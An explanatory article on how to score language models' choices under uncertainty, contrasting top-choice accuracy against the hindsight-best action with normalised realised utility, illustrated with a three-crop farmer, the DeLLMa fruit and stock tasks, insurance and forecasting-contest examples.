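# How to score a language model's choices under uncertainty: accuracy against the best action in hindsight, and normalised realised utility

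## What does it mean to score a choice made before the outcome is known?

Besides asking language models questions, people now ask them for help with choices such as which crop to plant, which shares to buy, or how much stock to order for a warehouse. Whoever makes such a choice has to commit before learning how the options will turn out, which is called decision-making under uncertainty. This also makes the choice hard to grade. The right answer to an arithmetic problem is available on the day of the test, but the best crop is clear only at harvest, when the grader knows things that nobody could have known at planting.

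Once the outcome is known, an evaluator can score the model's choice in two ways. Top-choice accuracy is the share of decisions in which the model picked the option that turned out best. Normalised utility is the value of the model's pick divided by the value of the option that turned out best. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used both to grade models that chose fruits to plant and stocks to buy. The underlying ideas predate language models and come from decision theory, the study of how to choose well. A farmer choosing among three crops for one field is enough to introduce them.

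### A farmer, three crops and the weather

In a decision problem, the decision-maker has a goal and some evidence about a set of options, and must pick one. The farmer here can plant rice, maize or sorghum, cannot split the field, and wants as much income from it as possible. The evidence is a seasonal forecast and local weather records.

Income depends on the weather as well as the crop. Decision theorists use the term "state of the world" for an unknown that affects the result but is outside the decision-maker's control. This example has two states, a wet year and a dry year, although a real farm faces many more because prices, pests and frosts also vary. The forecast and records together support a probability of 0.6 for wet and 0.4 for dry.

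| Crop | Utility in a wet year (probability 0.6) | Utility in a dry year (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 100 | 20 |
| Maize | 80 | 60 |
| Sorghum | 50 | 70 |

Tables like this have a long history in farm management. *Making Farm Decisions in a Risky World* (Nelson, Casler and Walker, 1978) gives one for a wheat grower who could sell at harvest for a guaranteed $35,000 or store the grain until April and receive $38,500, $32,500 or $29,500, depending on the price then.

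Each entry in the farmer's table is a utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the decision-maker. It need not be an amount of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example from Daniel Bernoulli: it can be sensible for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, but not for a pauper, because the same sum matters more to someone who has little. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every extra $1,000 of income is worth the same to this farmer, and count it as one unit of utility.

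Utilities have to show how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. The encyclopedia gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If staying dry with the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry and unencumbered 10, carrying the umbrella is better, by 5 to 4 on average. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home is better, by 4.4 to 4. An evaluator who knows only which outcomes a user prefers therefore does not yet know which choice to recommend.

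A probability can stand for one person's confidence, an objective chance, or the confidence that the evidence warrants. The 0.6 and 0.4 in the table are probabilities of the third kind. They stay the same even if a model misreads the farmer's forecast and becomes almost certain of a dry year.

### The best action given the evidence

The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, for an option $a$ and possible states $s$,

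$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,U(a,s),$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of the state and $U(a,s)$ is the utility of the option in that state. (This form assumes that the choice has no effect on the state. That is safe here, since planting rice does not bring rain.) For the three crops:

- Rice: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68
- Maize: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72
- Sorghum: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 58

The evidence-best action is the option with the highest expected utility given what was known at the time of choosing. Here that is maize, so the standard advice of decision theory is to plant it. Its expected utility of 72 is an average, and in any actual year maize brings in either 80 or 60.

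### The best action in hindsight

Now suppose the year turns out to be dry. Each crop has a realised utility, the utility it turned out to have: 20 for rice, 60 for maize and 70 for sorghum. The hindsight-best action is the option with the highest realised utility, which this year is sorghum. Papers on language models often call it the "ground-truth optimal action", which can mislead newcomers because it depends on how the weather turned out.

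If the year had been wet, rice would have been the hindsight-best action. Maize is the evidence-best action even though it comes second whether the year is wet or dry, because it never does badly, while rice and sorghum each do badly in one kind of year.

Suppose a model recommended maize and the year was dry. On top-choice accuracy the pick counts as wrong, and scores 0. On normalised utility it scores 60/70, or about 0.86. The same calculation for every crop in both years gives:

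| Pick | Wet year: hindsight-best? | Wet year: normalised utility | Dry year: hindsight-best? | Dry year: normalised utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | yes | 1.00 | no | 0.29 |
| Maize | no | 0.80 | no | 0.86 |
| Sorghum | no | 0.50 | yes | 1.00 |

Either score is hard to interpret without its chance level, the score expected from picking an option uniformly at random. With three crops and one winner, the chance level of top-choice accuracy is 1/3. For normalised utility, it depends on the values in the table. In a wet year, a random pick earns (100 + 80 + 50)/3 on average, or about 76.7, which is 0.77 of the best available. In a dry year, it earns an average of 50 out of a possible 70, or 0.71. A normalised utility of 0.75 on this problem may therefore be no better than chance, although a top-choice accuracy of 0.75 would be well above it.

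### Regret

An evaluator can subtract instead of dividing. Regret is the utility of the best action minus the utility of the chosen one, and its size depends on how the evaluator defines "best".

The idea of regret measured in hindsight goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. *Theories of Choice In Relation to Farmer Decisions* (Dillon and Heady, 1960) explains it to agricultural economists as the amount that must be added to a payoff to equal the best payoff in the same state. For maize that is 20 in a wet year and 10 in a dry one. For rice it is 0 and 50, and for sorghum 50 and 0. Savage used regret to choose in advance, without probabilities, by picking the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. The farmer would again plant maize, because its largest regret is 20, compared with 50 for rice or sorghum. Evaluators of language models use the same quantity as a score after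 the outcome is known.

Regret can also be measured against the evidence-best action. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compare the expected loss of the model's action with the lowest expected loss available under the true probabilities. (A loss is a utility with its sign reversed.) By this measure maize has a regret of 0, rice 72 − 68 = 4 and sorghum 14, whatever the weather turns out to be.

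Rice has an expected hindsight regret of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 50 = 20, maize 16 and sorghum 30. Each figure is exactly 16 higher than the same crop's regret against the evidence-best action. This difference is the average loss from not knowing the weather. A farmer who could foresee every year's weather would average 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88, while the best possible average without foresight is 72.

### Why evaluators score against outcomes

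Working out that maize was the evidence-best action required the 0.6, which is easy to supply in an invented example. Researchers who want to know the right choice for certain often invent the whole task. Sun and colleagues give a model a set of labelled past cases and one new case. They build the set so that the proportion of positive outcomes among comparable cases is exactly the probability the model should infer. They also state the loss from each kind of error, so they can calculate the optimal action.

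Simulated businesses allow a similar comparison. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) has models manage ordering for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks, and compares their costs with those of a reference program that reads the same weekly reports and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. The comparison is still not quite equal, because the reference program has the exact probabilities that drive the simulation, while the models get only a description in words.

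Nobody has such figures for a real farm. Liu and colleagues gave their models a 2021 report on the American fruit market and valued each fruit by its price times its yield in the following year. That year happened only once, and although government statistics record its apple and avocado prices, no source records how probable those prices were when the report came out. Similarly, for the farmer with three crops, one dry year is compatible with either a 40% or a 10% chance of drought.

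An evaluator could instead have experts write the answer key. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, considered this for a set of insurance-claim decisions but decided against it because it would have been costly and the answers would have depended on which experts were chosen. Realised outcomes are cheap to collect and leave little to dispute.

Researchers who test forecasts are in the same position. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) sets questions as of a past date, for example whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%, and scores each answer against what the statistics office later published. But forecasters report probabilities, which can be scored with formulas called proper scoring rules. Under these rules, honest reporting gives the best score on average,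 and as *AlphaBet* (2026) points out, the formulas need only the reported probability and the eventual outcome, not the true probabilities. A model that answers "maize" gives a choice without a probability, so the evaluator can use only the choice and the harvest.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision analysts have long distinguished the quality of a decision from the quality of its outcome. Nelson and colleagues warned their farmers at the start that "a good risky decision does not guarantee a good outcome". They defined a good decision as one that fits the decision-maker's information and objectives, which this report calls the evidence-best action. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) uses a looser definition, describing the correct play in poker as the one most likely to win. That play may not have the highest expected utility when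 some wins are bigger than others.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. One was a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the students had the same facts about the risk in both versions and were told to judge the thinking behind the decision.

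A decision can be good or bad, and so can its outcome, which gives four cases. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, built an experiment on these cases. A language-model agent reads about an earlier run that used either the more or the less reliable of two tools and either succeeded or failed. Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026) gives the four cases names drawn partly from poker. To place the farmer among them, suppose any income below 65 makes a bad year.

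| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Deserved win: maize in a wet year (80) | Bad beat: maize in a dry year (60) |
| **Bad decision** | Dumb luck: rice in a wet year (100) | Just deserts: rice in a dry year (20) |

Planting rice is a slightly worse decision than planting maize, with an expected utility 4 units lower. A good outcome also may not be the best one available. A farmer who plants maize and gets rain has a good year, but would have earned 20 more with rice.

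## How did the DeLLMa study use the two scores, and what did it find?

Liu and colleagues gave language models a choice very similar to that of the invented farmer with three crops, but used real prices and harvests. Their paper appeared online in 2024 and at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. It introduces DeLLMa (short for "decision-making large language model assistant"), a procedure that takes a model through an expected-utility calculation before it chooses. To test whether the procedure improved the models' choices, they used decisions whose outcomes were already known and scored the choices with both top-choice accuracy and normalised utility.

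DeLLMa defines both scores in the usual way. The optimal action is "the action that maximizes ground-truth utility", meaning the best action in hindsight, and normalised utility is the "ground-truth utility of the chosen action, normalized by the maximum ground-truth utility". The main text compares methods by accuracy alone, and normalised utility appears only in two plots in Appendix B.

### Choosing a fruit and choosing a stock

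In the Agriculture task, a farmer in California has ten acres and wants to know which fruit to plant next year. The evidence is a September 2021 report on the American fruit market from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), together with California's current yield and price for each fruit. The report is 8,721 words long, so each model first condensed it to about 700, and the researchers checked the summaries for factual errors. The table lists the seven fruits with the figures the models saw. The last column is yield multiplied by price.

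| Fruit | Yield per acre | Price | Revenue per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grapefruit | 457 boxes | $24.33 a box | $11,119 |
| Peach | 13.7 tons | $763 a ton | $10,453 |
| Lemon | 428 boxes | $23.30 a box | $9,972 |
| Pear | 15.6 tons | $565 a ton | $8,814 |
| Avocado | 2.87 tons | $2,430 a ton | $6,974 |
| Grape | 6.92 tons | $908 a ton | $6,283 |
| Apple | 19,000 lb | $0.244 a lb | $4,636 |

A fruit's realised utility is its price times its yield in the following year. This measures revenue, although the prompt asks for the most profit. A model that advised against avocados because of the cost of water in a drought would be answering the question as asked, but the score would give it no credit for considering that cost. The two citrus prices are also "on-tree" values, which exclude picking and packing, so they are not strictly comparable with the other prices.

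In the Stocks task, a trader with $10,000 buys one stock on 1 December 2023 and sells it on 29 December. The options are the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia, the video-game retailer GameStop, Google's parent company Alphabet, Disney, Meta, and SPY, a fund that tracks the American stock market. The only evidence is each stock's price in the 24 months before the purchase. The trader cannot split the money between stocks, because Liu and colleagues left portfolios for future work.

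Each task consists of 120 problems, one for every set of two or more options that can be formed from the seven:

$$21 + 35 + 35 + 21 + 7 + 1 = 120,$$

counting the pairs first and the full set of seven last. All 120 fruit problems share a single harvest, and all 120 stock problems a single month of trading, so they are much less informative than 120 independent decisions would be.

Neither the paper nor the README file for its code gives a formula for the realised utility of a stock. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues describe the goal as the maximum return over a one-month trading window. Realised utility could therefore be the value of the $10,000 at the end of the month or only the gain on it. These have different zero points, so they can give very different ratios for the same pick. The vertical axis of the stock plot runs from 40% to 100%, which hints that they used the gain.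 If they used final value, a pick would score 40% only by ending the month worth less than half as much as the best stock, which would be unusual for companies of this size. Accuracy is the same either way, since the stock with the largest gain also has the largest final value.

### How DeLLMa reaches a choice

DeLLMa has four steps. The model does the first three with help from an ordinary computer program, and the program does the last one alone.

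1. *List the states.* The model names the unknown factors that could affect the result, with a few possible values for each. For a choice between apples and avocados there are six factors: the climate, supply-chain disruption, and the change in price and in yield of each fruit. With all seven fruits there are 16 factors, and at three values each they combine into about 43 million possible states.

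2. *Forecast them.* The model labels each value with one of six phrases, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The program turns the phrases into the numbers 6 to 1 and rescales them into probabilities. GPT-4, the main model in the study, called continued drought "very likely", a mild improvement "somewhat likely" and a significant improvement "unlikely". Those labels become 6, 4 and 2, and then probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

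3. *Elicit utilities from rankings.* The program draws a sample of states and pairs each of them with each fruit. It then shows the model these pairs in overlapping batches, and the model ranks every batch by how well the farmer would do. A statistical method called a Bradley–Terry model converts the rankings into a number for each pair, giving higher numbers to the pairs that tend to win their comparisons.

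4. *Maximise expected utility.* The program averages the numbers for each fruit and returns the fruit with the highest average.

The forecasts in step 2 are crude. If a factor has three possible values, none can get a probability above 6/8, however high the model's confidence. The program also treats the factors as independent, so a sampled state with a continuing drought is no more likely than any other to have poor yields.

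The utilities in step 3 are the model's own estimates, made before the outcome. They aren't used in the scoring, which depends only on the following year's prices and yields or the stock's performance in December. To check the estimates, the researchers and five volunteers judged 412 comparisons of the same kind. They agreed with GPT-4 on 68.4% of them, about as often as they agreed with one another (67.0%).

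The study tests three variants. DeLLMa-Pairs uses the whole ranking of each batch, while DeLLMa-Top1 uses only the winner and treats the rest as equal. The simpler DeLLMa-Naive has the model rank a single batch of 50.

The study compares DeLLMa with three simpler baselines. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets the evidence and the options and answers directly. In self-consistency, it answers the same prompt five times with some randomness, and the majority answer is its final choice. The chain-of-thought baseline is the most similar to DeLLMa, because the model names the unknown factors, judges how likely they are, and then decides, but it has to do the whole calculation itself.

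DeLLMa needs much more computation than any of these. On a problem with four fruits, the full version of DeLLMa-Pairs made ten calls to GPT-4 and used about 20,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while zero-shot prompting made one call and used 495 tokens.

### What accuracy showed

On Agriculture, every variant of DeLLMa beat every baseline, and by a wider margin when there were more fruits to choose from. DeLLMa-Pairs and DeLLMa-Top1 did about equally well, and both were clearly ahead of DeLLMa-Naive. On Stocks, DeLLMa-Top1 came first and DeLLMa-Pairs second, while DeLLMa-Naive was only slightly better than the baselines. Liu and colleagues suggest that because stock prices are so volatile, a full ranking of many scenarios is mostly noise, but that a model can still pick a top scenario.

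They also compared DeLLMa with o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. DeLLMa picked the best fruit in 88 of the 120 Agriculture problems (73.3%), and o1-preview did so in 40 (33.3%). On the 120 Stocks problems, DeLLMa picked the best stock in 77 (64.2%) and o1-preview in 42 (35.0%). Picking at random would find the best option 30.4% of the time on average, so o1-preview was barely better than chance on either task. The comparison somewhat favours DeLLMa, since it sets DeLLMa's best configuration against a single plain prompt, but that doesn't easily explain a gap of 35 or more problems.

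GPT-4 and o1-preview date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are too old to be a guide to how well current models choose. The pattern of mistakes is still useful because it shows how top-choice accuracy treats different kinds of error.

Liu and colleagues report that the baselines "often underperform random guessing" on the larger sets, where a random pick is right 20% of the time with five options and 17% with six. (In the first version of the paper, they wrote "consistently" instead of "often".) They attribute this to the models following the sentiment of the report they had read, favouring whichever fruit it described most positively, and failing to consider how next year might differ. The shared harvest probably lowered accuracy further, because a model that always preferred grapefruit would get all 32 problems that contain both grapefruit and apples wrong.

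The appendix prints three of the zero-shot failures, each a choice between two fruits. In the first, GPT-4 multiplied price by yield, as in the table above, and picked grapefruit over apples. Apples were the right answer, but only because their revenue per acre rose about 2.4-fold relative to grapefruit in a single year. In the second, GPT-4 used the same calculation to pick lemons over pears and was wrong again. Last year's revenue is a simple guide to next year's, but neither choice seems unreasonable on the evidence supplied. The third failure is an outright error. GPT-4 picked grapes over avocados on the grounds that their higher yield made them more profitable per acre, but the figures in its own prompt put avocados ahead by $6,974 to $6,283. Top-choice accuracy scores all three answers as zero.

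A correct choice can also rest on poor reasoning. DeLLMa correctly chose apples over grapefruit, and the model's stated reason was that apples were "a more reliable choice". But in the apple scenario that the model ranked highest, the price of apples rises and their yield stays the same, while both the price and the yield of grapefruit rise. Given the two fruits' starting prices and yields, grapefruit would almost certainly have earned more in that scenario.

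Liu and colleagues also checked how much the probabilities contributed by replacing the forecasts with equal probabilities for every value, so that continued drought was as likely as a significant improvement. With 16 sampled states per fruit, GPT-4's accuracy on Agriculture fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%, a loss of two problems out of 120. Google's Gemini 1.5 also lost two, while Anthropic's Claude 3 lost ten, dropping from 40.8% to 32.5%. For two of the three models, most of DeLLMa's advantage seems to have come from comparing fruits across many imagined futures, and little from knowing which futures were likely.

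### What normalised utility added

The two plots in Appendix B have no printed values, but their captions describe how the leading methods compared. On Agriculture, the leading methods rank in the same order as they do for accuracy. DeLLMa-Pairs is slightly ahead of DeLLMa-Top1, and both beat DeLLMa-Naive and the baselines at every size of option set.

The result for Stocks is less clear. DeLLMa-Top1 is more accurate than DeLLMa-Pairs, but in the caption to the normalised-utility plot, Liu and colleagues describe it only as "competitive" with DeLLMa-Pairs. It may have found the best stock more often without earning clearly more money, which would happen if DeLLMa-Pairs tended to pick a close second when it missed. Liu and colleagues suggest more generally that clear preferences may be hard to elicit from GPT-4 for financial decisions. Neither caption ranks the baselines against each other,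 so the study leaves open whether the two scores give the same ranking.

The plots differ more in scale than in how they rank the methods. The accuracy plot for Agriculture starts at 0%, whereas the normalised-utility plot starts at 70%. Methods that seldom found the best fruit apparently still obtained most of the available revenue. Even a random pick can do that, as with the three crops. If every fruit had earned the same in the following year as in the table, a random pick from all seven would have been right one time in seven, but would have obtained 75% of the best fruit's revenue on average. A reader who saw only the accuracy plot could therefore overestimate how much money a farmer would lose by following the baselines' advice.

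### Why the tasks cannot be reused unchanged

Both tasks depend on the model not knowing what happened next. Liu and colleagues took care over this for stocks by using a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to predict an outcome in December. But a later model's training data may well include text about the stock market in December 2023, so a good score could reflect memory instead of judgement. This problem, known as leakage or contamination, matters in practice because later work has used the same tasks, including DecisionFlow, a method for improving models' decisions.

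The fruit outcomes were public even earlier. In *California Yields Most Citrus per Acre*, McGill (2022) reported in September 2022 that USDA had published yields and prices for the 2021–22 citrus season. USDA's statistics service published the 2022 figures for California's other fruits in May 2023 (USDA NASS, 2023). Both dates fall before the release of the GPT-4 version in the study, so its training data could have included some of the answers. If so, GPT-4 made little use of them, since it did worse than chance on many of the larger sets when asked directly, though a stronger model might recall more.

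Recall of this kind can distort results even when a model never quotes the answer. ABFER's *Discussion* (2026), slides from the Asian Bureau of Finance and Economic Research, summarises a test of this. Researchers had a language model predict stock returns from news, and estimated for each case how likely it was that the model was remembering the period. When that estimate was one standard deviation higher, the forecasts' apparent predictive effect was larger by about 32% of its baseline size. The figure was about 12% when the same model predicted companies' investment spending from their earnings calls. For events after the model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends), the link with memory was no longer statistically significant, but the forecasts could still predict outcomes. A score on old data therefore mixes real skill with recall.

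The simplest remedy is to use decisions whose outcomes became known only after the training cutoff of every model being compared. An evaluator could keep the design of the DeLLMa tasks and replace the data with a newer USDA report or a more recent month of share prices. Such a test soon goes out of date, because the next generation of models will have the outcomes in its training data. The approach also works better for stocks than for fruit. The Stocks task resolves in four weeks, but the last fruit statistics came out 20 months after the September 2021 report, and AI companies are likely to replace most of the tested models in that time.

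Live evaluation goes further by having models decide before anyone knows the outcome. *Time Travel is Cheating* (2025) introduced DeepFund, which connects models to the stock market and gives them data published after each model's training cutoff. Its developers tested nine leading models on tasks that included making investment decisions and managing a portfolio. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made net trading losses. Leakage cannot have inflated those results, but a live test is hard to repeat. A model tested six months later faces a different market, so its profit or loss can't be compared directly with earlier results unless the evaluator accounts for how the market moved.

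A simulator avoids both the wait and the changing market. In Deb and Krishnan's simulated electronics business, for example, the program generates demand and deliveries as it runs, so an evaluator can produce new outcomes for each test or give several models identical conditions. Simulators are less realistic, though, and a model that manages a simulated warehouse well may still misjudge a real fruit market, where the relevant facts are scattered through a long report.

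## What behaviour does top-choice accuracy reward?

The formula for top-choice accuracy over $N$ decision problems is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a_i^*],$$

where $a_i$ is the model's pick in problem $i$, $a_i^*$ is the hindsight-best action, and the bracket is worth 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. (An evaluator needs an extra rule for problems in which two options tie.)

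The formula uses outcomes that are already known. To find out what behaviour it rewards, take a single problem before the outcome is known and work out the average score for picking option $a$. If $a^*(s)$ is the best option in state $s$, then

$$\begin{aligned} E[\text{score of } a] &= \sum_s P(s)\,\mathbf{1}[a = a^*(s)] \\ &= P(a \text{ turns out best}). \end{aligned}$$

A model that maximises its expected accuracy therefore picks the option most likely to turn out best. Utilities matter only in determining which option is best in each state. How far ahead that option is, and how badly it does in the other states, make no difference.

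For the farmer with three crops, rice has an expected accuracy of 0.6, sorghum 0.4 and maize 0. A model that always recommended rice would earn the farmer 68 on average, while one that always recommended maize would earn 72, even though maize is never the best crop in hindsight.

### Cheap insurance against a rare loss

Suppose that insurance costs 15 and covers a 2% chance of losing 1,000. Going without it costs 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 on average, so buying it has the lower expected cost. Real insurers usually charge more than the average loss, which makes this an unusually good offer, and even someone with no dislike of risk should accept it. But the loss fails to happen 98% of the time, and each time it does, going without was the hindsight-best action. Over 1,000 such decisions, the two policies compare as follows:

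| | Always insure | Never insure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected accuracy | 2% | 98% |

The gap arises because the two criteria have different thresholds for buying the insurance. On expected cost, it's worth buying once the chance of a loss exceeds 15/1,000, or 1.5%. On accuracy, the chance must exceed 50%, even if the possible loss is a million. Many precautions work like this insurance. A farmer who pays to protect an orchard against frost will usually find in spring that there was no frost, and most of those payments would be scored as mistakes on accuracy.

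### A safe option that never comes first

Accuracy can also reward the wrong choice when there is no rare disaster. In this example, option A yields 50 whatever happens, while a coin flip decides which of B and C yields 90 and which yields 0.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Chance of being hindsight-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 0 | 45 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 90 | 45 | 1/2 |

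Option A has the highest expected utility, but one of the other two options always turns out better. A model that always picks A scores 0%, while one that picks at random scores 33%, so below-chance accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model chooses badly.

The result depends on all three options being available. If the choice were between A and B alone, each would be best in hindsight half the time. With C added, A is never best in hindsight, even though C is no better than B and the expected utilities of A and B haven't changed.

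DeLLMa's Stocks task contains an option a little like A. SPY, the stock-market fund, appears alongside individual companies in 63 of the 120 problems. Its return is a weighted average of the returns on hundreds of shares, so it can't be higher than the best of them. The task includes only six companies, so SPY can still come first, but only if every company on the list does worse than the market. If each of the six had an independent, even chance of doing worse, SPY would be the best of all seven options with a probability of 1/64, or 1.6%, while a random pick would be right 14.3% of the time. Technology shares tend to rise and fall together, so the true probability is probably higher than 1.6%, but a model that always recommended SPY would still be likely to score poorly on the larger sets.

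Whether SPY would be good advice depends on the trader. SPY may not have the highest average payoff, as A does, because standard finance theory predicts higher average returns for shares that swing more sharply with the market. If every dollar is worth the same to the trader, a volatile share could be both the evidence-best action and the one most likely to perform best. But if a loss would hurt more than an equal gain would help, SPY could have the highest expected utility, and a model would seldom earn accuracy credit for choosing it. Liu and colleagues told their models to maximise profit, which gives them little reason to be this cautious, but many people who ask for investment advice do care about losses.

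### The case for accuracy

One advantage of accuracy is that the evaluator only needs to know which option turned out best, even if records of the others are incomplete. Errors in the measured utilities matter only if they change which option is best.

Accuracy also stays the same under any change to the utility scale that keeps outcomes in the same order. For example, an evaluator could replace each income with its logarithm without changing any model's score. This is useful because evaluators usually know that a user prefers more money to less, but seldom know how much an extra $1,000 would matter to that user.

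Accuracy uses only the order of the outcomes, so it also can't always agree with expected utility. In the earlier umbrella example, two sets of utilities put the outcomes in the same order but favoured different choices. Under both sets, carrying the umbrella is best in hindsight whenever it rains, which is 60% of the time, so accuracy rewards carrying it. Any other score that used only the order of the outcomes would have the same problem.

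A third advantage is that no single outcome can dominate the score. Each of DeLLMa's 120 problems can add at most 0.83 percentage points. If an evaluator added up dollars instead, one share that rose tenfold could outweigh dozens of ordinary decisions, and the ranking of models might depend on which ones happened to pick it. Averaging a ratio for each problem also limits this effect. Limiting the influence of extreme outcomes is useful when they are flukes that reveal little about the quality of the choice, but it is harmful in the insurance example, where the rare large loss is the reason to buy.

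Accuracy also allows comparisons between tasks that have no unit in common. There is no obvious way to convert revenue per acre into a month's return on a share, but an evaluator can still compare how often a model picks the best fruit and the best stock, for example 60% and 40% of the time. The comparison is fair if the sets of options are the same size, as they are in DeLLMa, or if the evaluator corrects for chance.

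For some users, picking the winner is the goal. Someone who bets a fixed sum on one horse, at the same odds for every horse, gains nothing if it finishes a close second. The bettor's utility is all-or-nothing, so betting on the horse most likely to win maximises both expected accuracy and expected utility.

### Scores that match the instructions

A closely related problem arises in forecasting when people ask for a single best forecast of a number without explaining what "best" means, and then choose a score. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) illustrates this with a simulation in which three forecasters predict the daily value of a volatile asset 100,000 times. A statistician knows the process that generates the values and reports the true average for each day. An optimist always answers 5, and a pessimist always answers 0.05.

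The statistician knows the most and has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist narrowly wins on absolute error, with 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97. The optimist wins on relative error, which divides the size of the miss by the forecast, with 0.87 to the statistician's 0.97.

These odd results arise because each score rewards a different kind of forecast. Reporting the mean minimises expected squared error, while reporting the median (the value the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below) minimises expected absolute error. The asset's value is usually small and occasionally very large, so its median is less than half its mean. Gneiting added a fourth forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge but adjusted the forecast to suit each score. This forecaster tied with the statistician on squared error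 and beat everyone on the other measures.

Gneiting calls a score consistent for an instruction if following the instruction gives the best expected score. Squared error, for example, is consistent for an instruction to report the mean, and absolute error for an instruction to report the median. He argues that evaluators should either disclose the score in advance, or name the quantity they want and use a score consistent for it.

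The idea applies directly to decision problems, because Gneiting treats a forecast as a special case of choosing an action. Average realised utility, before any normalisation, is a consistent score for the instruction to maximise expected utility. Top-choice accuracy is consistent for a different instruction, to name the option most likely to turn out best. DeLLMa prompted models to maximise profit but compared methods by accuracy in the main text. A model that followed the prompt perfectly could in principle have scored worse than one that didn't, much as the statistician scored worse than the pessimist.

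With a finite list of options, accuracy singles out the one most likely to be the winner. This is harder when forecasting a continuous quantity, whose most likely value is its mode. Gneiting left open whether any score singles out the mode exactly, and *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) lists it among the quantities for which no such score exists.

Human forecasters may adapt to a mismatched score, but there is no reason to expect this of a language model that was never trained on it. The mismatch can still affect what people end up using, because developers use scores to decide which prompts, methods and models to keep. If they used accuracy as a reward in training, it would push the model itself towards the actions most likely to be best in hindsight.

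### Contests with a single prize

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best average score by reporting honestly. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains that this advantage can disappear when a forecasting contest gives a prize only to the top scorer.

They give an example with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the event has a probability of 0.8, and the second believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which by her own estimate has a probability of 0.2. If she instead reports a probability above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, so her estimated chance of winning rises to 0.8. The dishonest forecast lowers her expected score but, by her estimate, makes her four times as likely to win the prize.

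Contestants have used this kind of strategy. In 2017 the data-science platform Kaggle ran a contest to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five and win a prize.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that contests do not always reward boldness, because a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by being too cautious. Suppose one contestant knows that each event has a 0.9 chance of happening, while the rivals know nothing and always report 0.5. Under the usual quadratic scoring rule, an honest report of 0.9 beats the rivals only if more than 70% of the events happen, whereas a report of 0.7 beats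 them if more than 60% do. The cautious report has a worse expected score but a better chance of winning, and Monroe and colleagues prove that this incentive persists however many events there are.

Top-choice accuracy treats options as a contest treats forecasters, with no credit for a close second. An option's chance of coming first therefore depends on the spread of its possible results as well as their average. Volatility can improve that chance for an option with a below-average payoff, as it does for B and C in the coin-flip example. But accuracy doesn't always reward risk. An option whose average is well above the others is more likely to come first if its results are steady, since a bad result is the main way it could lose first place.

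The parallel is limited because contestants deliberately change their reports to win, while a crop can't change its yield to beat another crop. A model's accuracy also doesn't depend on what other models pick. But a public leaderboard brings back some of the contest incentives, because developers may prefer an erratic method that might come first to a steadier one with a higher average score.

### Treatments ranked by their probability of being best

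Medical researchers have debated almost exactly the quantity that top-choice accuracy rewards. When several treatments exist for a condition, they often use network meta-analysis, a method that combines many trials to compare all the treatments, including pairs that no trial has tested against each other. They can then rank treatments by the probability that each has the best average effect. This probability equals the expected accuracy of picking that treatment, if the pick could later be scored against the true average effects. In *Agreement between ranking metrics in network meta-analysis*, Chiocchia, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues (2020) re-analysed 232 network meta-analyses, 83 of which had originally reported this probability.

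*Introducing the treatment hierarchy question in network meta-analysis* (Salanti, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example of how uncertainty affects the ranking. Three drugs have the same estimated effect, but the estimates differ in precision. The drug with the most precise estimate has a 26% probability of being best, the next 33%, and the one with the least precise estimate 41%. The evidence gives no reason to expect this last drug to work better than the others, but its true effect could be much better or much worse than the estimate. When a placebo is included in the ranking, the same drug is also the most likely of the three to come third or last, again with a probability of 41%.

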